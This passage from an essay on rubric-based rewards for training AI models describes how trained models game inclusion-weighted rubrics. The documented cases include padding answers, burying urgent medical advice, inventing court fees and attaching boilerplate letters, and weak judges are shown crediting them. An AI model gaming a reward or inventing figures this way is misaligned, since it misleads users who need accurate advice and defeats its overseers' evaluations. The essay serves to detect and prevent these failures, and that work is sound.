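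The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. All six items in the illustrative rubric also reward inclusion, so a model could exploit them in the same way.

Padding is the most obvious way to raise a rubric score without improving the advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers became four times as long during training. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that said the advice to get medical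 help shouldn't be buried.

The researchers saw the incentive before they trained anything, by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

A model trained to write 42% less scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, hardly better than before. It helped more to stop adding up points for separate criteria. The score rose to 34.9 when the judge gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, with the wording unchanged, and to 36.7 when the judge scored the whole list with one overall judgement. Both were still well below the untrained model's 54.1. All these scores came from an LLM judge, not physicians.

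Adding up separate items can therefore make a poor reward. For training on the deposit question, a developer could give credit for items 1, 2 and 6 only if an answer passed all three and didn't bury the first step under other material. But the effect may depend on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, ordinary training with added-up criteria improved the answers, and judges who didn't see the rubric agreed.

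False precision is harder to detect because it looks like helpful detail. An assistant that lacks the correct court fee could pass item 5 by inventing one. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers contained more factual claims, and more incorrect ones, as training went on. A developer can reduce the incentive to invent a fee by also accepting "The fee depends on the size of your claim, and the court publishes a list" under item 5. Invented figures should reduce the whole reward to zero, as invented paper content did in peer review.

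An assistant could satisfy item 3 with boilerplate, by attaching a letter that begins "Dear [name], I am writing about [issue]" to every reply. These experiments didn't test scripts, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that models can earn credit for safety by adding a standard disclaimer, and a standard letter would earn credit the same way. The rubric should allow blanks only for facts that the user hasn't given, so if the tenant has mentioned the date and the amount, the letter should include both.

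Weak judges make it easier for answers to earn credit they don't deserve. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to pass a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Item 5 invites this mistake because it requires the costs of every course, so the judge should list each course and quote its costs from the answer before giving a verdict.

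*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests monitoring the problem by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another company's model family score the same answers every 20 training steps. The developer then counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts. The method also removes some criteria at random during training, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins. A second judge can expose lenient scoring, but it will miss anything the rubric omits. To find those omissions, the developer needs people or judges who compare the answers without seeing the rubric.

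### Validating the rubric

A pilot could begin with about 60 real questions, each answered by several assistants. Some of the questions should come from users who leave out a fact, want sympathy or face a decision about values. Two people would first decide independently which of the six items apply to each question. If they often disagree, the final scores won't be comparable, however clear the items are. The pilot would also identify any item that nearly every answer passes, which would need a stricter definition or more varied examples.

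The raters would then calibrate on batches of 20 answers until the rules stopped changing, and freeze the rubric before a final test on new answers.

The final test needs enough answers to keep the margin of error small. If two raters agree on 85% of answers, the margin is about 16 percentage points either way with 20 answers and about 5 with 200. The evaluator should report raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and all four counts for each item. Agreement on items 2 and 6 will look better than it is if both raters automatically fail every answer that has no step. Recalculating agreement using only the answers that both raters passed on item 1 would show whether they can judge conditions and signs of success.

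The evaluator should then run the two-way edit test on both the human raters and the LLM judge. With six items, the test can be more detailed, because each edit can remove a single component. For instance, deleting the $60 fee and the other details about court and mediation should change only the score on item 5. If the score on item 4 changes too, raters are probably not counting a choice unless its tradeoffs are stated.

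The last stage is a randomised trial of what users do, in which people with a real deposit problem receive either a general or a specific answer. A lawyer should check both answers first so that nobody receives a false one. Three weeks later, the researchers would ask, "What have you done about your deposit since then?" They would not ask whether people had followed the advice, because that would favour the vaguer answer. They could also ask for the date and a copy of any letter, and whether the landlord had paid.

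To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who write to their landlord, such a trial would need about 385 people for each answer. Comparing the complete answer with six others, each missing one component, would take about 2,700 people. That would be expensive, but it would show which items predict what people do, so an evaluator could drop the rest.
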